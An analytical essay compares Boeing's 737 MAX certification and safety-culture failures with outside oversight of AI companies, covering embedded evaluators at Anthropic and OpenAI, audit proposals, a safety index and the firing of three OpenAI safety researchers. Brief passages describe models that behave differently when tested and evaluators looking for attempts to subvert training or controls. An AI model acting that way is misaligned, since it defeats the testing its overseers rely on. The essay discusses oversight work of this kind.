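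A new legal duty also doesn't give a regulator the engineers to carry it out. Two months after the law passed, the inspector general found that the FAA was short of engineering resources and still lacked thorough oversight of Boeing's unit members, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). During the effort to fix the MAX, the FAA ran simulator tests that were supposed to replace the failed assumption about how quickly pilots would react to an MCAS failure. Staff of the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

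### How outsiders get into AI companies

No US agency has to approve an advanced AI model before a company uses or releases it, so AI has no direct counterpart to delegated certification. Outside inspection depends mostly on voluntary agreements with the companies.

Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a more demanding system in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. They define an audit as rigorous checking by a third party with deep and secure access to confidential information. The auditor would verify a company's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal has four "assurance levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

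The MAX shows why the difference between levels matters. An auditor who confirmed that Boeing's certification documents were complete and properly signed would have learned little about MCAS. To find the problem, someone had to compare the 2012 simulator result with the 2016 redesign, which were in different parts of the company's records.

Until recently, outside testers of AI models often saw only the final version, shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, explained why this is inadequate. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst failures could happen during that period. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave differently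 when it can tell that it is being tested. Testers who see only the final model miss how it developed, whereas the FAA officials who approved the 737 MAX manual had an early version of MCAS in mind and missed the later changes.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that each leading AI company give outside evaluators continuing access, much the same as employees have. These embedded assessors would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not other companies followed.

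### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October, Anthropic began giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

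METR's first assessment under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used that exception to redact most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

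Anthropic's reason is plausible, since techniques that speed up AI research are valuable to competitors. Confidentiality is normal in aviation too, and the public never sees most of what Boeing gives the FAA. But the FAA can refuse a certificate because of evidence it keeps secret. METR's influence comes mainly from what it publishes, so a redaction weakens METR more than it would weaken a regulator.

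Money is a smaller problem for METR, which says it runs on donations, although AI companies also supply it with access and with tokens, the units in which they meter the use of their models. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said that the money should come from a shared pool or from government, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the team doing the evaluations might not, so its members are closer to the position of a Boeing unit member.

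OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had responded to Amodei's proposal by promising "employee level" access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

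Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They are looking for signs that models try to subvert their training or the controls on them, and checking whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

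NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but he praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. He hoped the pilot would lead to the fuller commitment. Whether it does will depend on what happens when these short agreements end.

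### Where the comparison with Boeing holds

Embedded assessors have a clear advantage over unit members because they work for somebody else. A METR employee who reaches an unwelcome conclusion about Anthropic doesn't need Anthropic's approval for a promotion. The assessors can also publish much of what they find, whereas the unit members who knew about the 2012 simulator test told nobody outside Boeing.

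The assessors still depend on the company for access. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with AI companies had shaped the design of an earlier round of assessments. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it has given them. METR had disclosed the ties itself, and in a field this small it would be hard to find qualified evaluators without any. The point about revocation is harder to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors, so Amodei's comparison is more accurate about where the assessors work than about how much power they have.

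Assessors also have less time than unit members had. Boeing's staff planned how to present MCAS in 2013 and strengthened it in 2016, and the first crash was in 2018. Many unit members were there throughout. An assessor with six weeks would have needed to know which meeting minutes to ask for. AI development moves faster than aircraft development, but a short visit is still more likely to find problems that the company already suspects.

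Assessors also lack an agreed standard to check against. Stanciuc noted in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Without such tests, two competent teams could examine the same model and disagree about whether it was safe enough, and the company could act on whichever answer it preferred. But a standard alone would not be enough. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX's certification had complied with the rules.

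The unit member who worried about MCAS in 2016 worked under a regulator that could have stopped the aircraft, but did not tell the regulator about the concern. Today, if METR's embedded assessors found a danger that Anthropic refused to fix, they could publish their conclusion, with redactions, but no US agency would have to decide whether the model was safe to use.

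## What the 2024 expert panel found at Boeing, and how AI companies' culture is judged

### How the panel worked

An outsider could not have learned from Boeing's certification documents why the unit members who knew about the 2012 simulator test kept it from the FAA. So when Congress ordered a review of Boeing after the crashes, it asked about culture as well as procedures. The expert panel had to judge how far Boeing's safety management fostered a safety culture, whether staff who did delegated work had absorbed "a commitment to safety above all other priorities", and whether Boeing could make sound decisions on the FAA's behalf. Congress did not ask the panel to investigate particular accidents.

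The panel had 24 members: two NASA specialists, five FAA employees, six union representatives, eight people from airlines and other aerospace companies, two academic engineers and a lawyer. Some had a stake in the outcome, including the manager of the FAA office that handled Boeing's certification, officials from the unions that represent Boeing's machinists and engineers, and Javier de Luis of MIT, who had lost a sister in one of the MAX crashes. People with no connection to Boeing would have been more detached but would have known less about where to look for problems.

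The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024 and divided the evidence among three teams, according to the report the FAA published. One team studied more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. Another analysed seven staff surveys that Boeing and two unions had already carried out. The third organised more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each, at six Boeing sites or online. The interviewees ranged from assembly workers to a member of Boeing's board, and some were FAA staff.

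Boeing had some control over what the panel saw and could repeat. All requests went through two company contacts. Members signed non-disclosure agreements, which kept proprietary material out of the report and prevented members from using assistants to search that material. Some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Employees may say less after such a briefing, so the panel was more likely to miss problems than to exaggerate them. A bigger weakness is the lack of numbers. The panel relied mainly on qualitative methods and often wrote that "many" or "some" employees held a view without giving a count, so readers can tell that distrust existed at Boeing but not how common it was.

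### Boeing's commitments and its employees' experience

By 2023, Boeing seemed from its public documents to have taken the crashes seriously. Its board had created a permanent safety committee in 2019 and separated the jobs of chair and chief executive. The FAA had accepted the airliner division's safety management system (SMS) in 2020, and a chief aerospace safety officer had led the company's safety programme since 2021.

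Panel member Tracy Dillinger of NASA told senators at an April 2024 hearing that 95% of employees who responded to one survey did not know who the new safety chief was (Cantwell, *Opening Statement*, 2024). Boeing also changed its safety policy. In April 2022 the policy included the words "we make safety our top priority", which Boeing replaced with "safety is our foundation" in August 2023, while the panel was at work. The new wording may not have affected anyone's work. More worryingly, the panel repeatedly asked Boeing for evidence of its commitment to safety above all other priorities, and found that what it received did not match the company's descriptions.

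In 2019, Boeing launched Speak Up, an online portal where employees could report safety concerns confidentially. But employees told the panel that they doubted its anonymity, and they generally preferred to tell their manager. A good manager can often fix a problem quickly, but managers did not consistently enter these reports into the SMS, so the panel could not verify that anyone had tracked and resolved them. A manager could also end up investigating a report from their own reporting chain while deciding the pay and promotion of the people involved. Employees did not always hear what happened to their reports. At the hearing, de Luis described "a very real fear of retribution and payback" among people who held their ground.

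The expert panel recommended that every Boeing site have an Aviation Safety Action Program, which already existed for the machinists' union in Washington state. The company, the union and the FAA run the programme together. A mechanic who isn't sure they fitted the locking pins on an aircraft panel can report it without being fired, and the regulator sees the report. De Luis valued this visibility even more than the protection, and argued that somebody would have objected to MCAS if enough people had seen the design. The MAX's history only partly supports this, because a unit member questioned the reliance on a single sensor in 2015 and Boeing delivered the aircraft anyway.

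The SMS had a similar weakness. In its 2009 letter predicting small benefits from an SMS, Boeing also said its "first and foremost concern" was that new rules should not disrupt its existing safety systems. Fourteen years later, employees told the panel that the SMS was not supposed to disrupt those systems. It ran alongside them, and staff in many roles doubted that it would last. Boeing had concentrated on risk management, one of the four parts of an SMS. De Luis compared the documentation to giving a learner driver the statute book when they needed the driver's manual.

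Boeing counted how many people completed SMS training but did not measure whether they could use what they had learned. The courses did improve, from academic lessons in 2021 to realistic scenarios in 2023, and the panel praised a scheme in which trained employees taught their colleagues. The panel also asked for data on whether Boeing's reforms to delegated certification were working, but Boeing supplied none.

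Those reforms included a 2021 reorganisation that moved the management of unit members away from the design engineers and business units. The panel agreed that this reduced opportunities for retaliation. But some engineers said they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Retaliation also remained possible through salaries and through the ranking Boeing used to choose staff for temporary layoff. Some unit members said their managers had begun to treat them differently, or had reassigned them without being asked, after concerns about interference arose. An outsider could not have seen these problems from the new organisation chart.

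Executive pay gives a rough measure of how much weight Boeing put on product safety. Boeing mentioned product safety frequently when it explained executive pay in its 2023 notice to shareholders. The company performance score behind the 2022 bonuses was 116%. Operational performance contributed 15 of those 116 points, and product safety made up a third of the 15, or 5 points. If the company had scored nothing on product safety and nothing else had changed, an executive would have lost about 4% of the award.

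In his *Oral Statement* (2024), Najmedin Meshkati, an engineering professor who served on the panel, told senators that a company with a healthy safety culture pays equal, or at least proportional, attention to safety and to production and profit. Four per cent looks low by that standard, although executives faced some other pressure to attend to safety. The board could also consider safety when judging an individual's performance, and since 2020 it could reclaim bonuses after certain safety violations. The long-term incentive scheme had a safety condition too, but executives could meet it by completing the SMS training course.

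### What has changed since the review

The panel gave Boeing six months to produce an action plan, and the FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, cut this to 90 days. In *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations (44 for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both) and said it was tracking the completion of each. The panel had doubted that the FAA could oversee Boeing's SMS effectively. It had also heard of FAA managers making agreements with Boeing that overruled the agency's oversight team without consulting it.

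In June 2025 the NTSB completed its investigation of the door plug that had torn away from the Alaska Airlines jet. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair damaged rivets, and nobody refitted the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody recorded the removal, as required, so no inspector knew to check. The Board blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA and judged that Boeing's SMS, which the FAA had already accepted, had been inadequate in the two years before the accident.

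Boeing's SMS was voluntary at the time of the accident. In April 2024 the FAA required manufacturers like Boeing to have one by 2027. The agency has also regained some confidence in Boeing, and in September 2025 it let the company resume issuing the final airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft, in alternate weeks with the agency's own inspectors. That decision is evidence that the factories' work has improved, but much weaker evidence that mechanics now trust Speak Up.

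### Whether a campaign about values can help

Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, saw the company's culture as the root of its problems. In early 2025 Boeing adopted five new values: safety and quality, people focus, trust, ownership, and innovation. Ortberg told staff that "changing our culture starts with each of us".

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who has written a book about the MAX, argues in *What's wrong with Boeing's approach to culture change* (2025) that this is the wrong remedy. He thinks companies can seldom change adults' values by design but can change what people do by changing how the organisation works. A company that wants quality needs enough staff working on quality, and they should answer to a senior executive instead of a local business manager. Hopkins also objects to making every employee responsible for the culture, because only the chief executive has the power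 to change the organisation's structure.

Hopkins would start with a new reporting system in which employees report any concern in writing, without having to decide whether it counts as an incident. Each report would go to the employee's supervisor, a more senior manager and a central safety office whose head reported to the chief executive. The supervisor would have to reply, and everyone who received the report would see the answer. The safety office would assess the risk in every report and check that managers were dealing with the most serious ones. Every three months, each site would award at least $1,000 for the most useful report. Hopkins would not reward the number of reports, because too many would swamp the system.

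Ortberg argued for the campaign by saying that culture can change only if everyone lives by the values. The panel's findings lend this some support. Many employees did not know what Boeing's safety culture programme was for, and the panel wanted clearer communication about it. Hopkins's system would also depend on supervisors who took bad news seriously, and a worker can quote a published value to a manager who wants to skip a check. But Boeing had already been promoting the habits of "Seek, Speak & Listen" since 2020, and the panel saw attention to speaking but little or none to seeking or listening. A new list of values will probably do no better unless managers also have to answer the reports they receive.

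Hopkins's proposal to replace just culture with a no-blame system is less convincing. Boeing would promise not to punish employees who report problems or anyone they report. Hopkins thinks employees will stay silent if the company keeps any right to discipline them. That may be true at Boeing, where distrust is strong. But a mechanic who learned that a colleague had faked an inspection could then protect the colleague by reporting it. ASRS has received more than two million reports without offering that much protection, although the FAA does not employ the pilots who submit them.

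### What outside ratings of AI companies measure

Outsiders who rate AI companies have much less evidence than the Boeing panel had. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's seven expert reviewers used evidence up to 3 June from public material and a survey that five of the companies completed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with a C+, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

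Three of the indicators concern whistleblowing, and two of these rest on documents and companies' statements. One covers how much of its whistleblowing policy a company publishes. The other rates the policy's quality on 29 items, each scored from 0 to 10, and also takes survey answers into account. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while the other five companies scored 1.0 or lower.

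The third indicator covers how a company has treated people who raised concerns, based on documented cases, non-disclosure agreements, leaders' behaviour, leaks and resignations. It comes closest to evidence from staff, but relies mostly on cases that have become public. As an example of good practice, the institute suggests an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

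Boeing in 2023 would probably have done well on much of the policy scoring. It had a confidential portal, an ombudsperson for unit members, a safety committee on its board and compulsory training. The indicator for past treatment of staff would have revealed more, because whistleblowers had gone to Congress, but some of their most important evidence became public only after two aircraft had crashed. Among AI companies, the reviewers thought Meta's policy scores were reasonable, but said it had undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

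One of the Boeing panel's findings has a close parallel in the index. All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work. The institute also gives a zero when it finds no information, so some companies may collect this data privately. A company's policy can also understate its legal obligations. Anthropic scored zero for giving people a progress update within three months of reporting a concern, but California's SB 53 requires the developers it covers to send monthly updates to staff who use their internal anonymous channel.

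The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. Its grades also don't show how much culture counted, because reviewers gave each company one grade for governance and accountability as a whole and chose how to weigh the indicators. Anthropic's B in that category could reflect its treatment of staff, its published policy or its legal structure.

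Ratings based on documents may also encourage companies to produce documents for their own sake. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons for AI from disasters including the MAX crashes, warns that incentives can lead people to carry out risk management as an end in itself. A low score on the policy indicators is therefore more informative than a high one, because a company with no reporting channel has probably made it harder for staff to raise concerns, but employees may be afraid to use even an excellent policy.

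### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, too late for the index to cover, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

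The researchers disagreed in public and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was told that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that "talking to METR" was part of the job and that the company had not explained further. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI models, and the letter said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

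These accounts aren't enough to determine why OpenAI dismissed them. An outsider would need to see the messages, the policies and the investigation's findings, and to know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff who did not work on safety. The company may have had a good reason, since employees aren't entitled to send an evaluator anything they like just because it has access, and companies with a just culture still punish deliberate violations. Three dismissals are also little evidence of how the rest of the staff feel.

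Even if OpenAI was right, the dispute could still discourage people from speaking. The three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about their dismissals had already made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. Staff who don't know which exchange with METR broke the rule may tell evaluators less. OpenAI could reduce that risk by explaining the rule without revealing the sensitive information. An anonymous staff survey could show whether people had become more cautious.

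Boeing's unit members have more legal protection in this respect, because the 2020 law bars the company from obstructing their contact with the FAA. SB 53 protects AI company employees who report certain serious dangers to the authorities, but METR is a private nonprofit, so an OpenAI employee deciding how much to tell METR depends largely on OpenAI's own rules.
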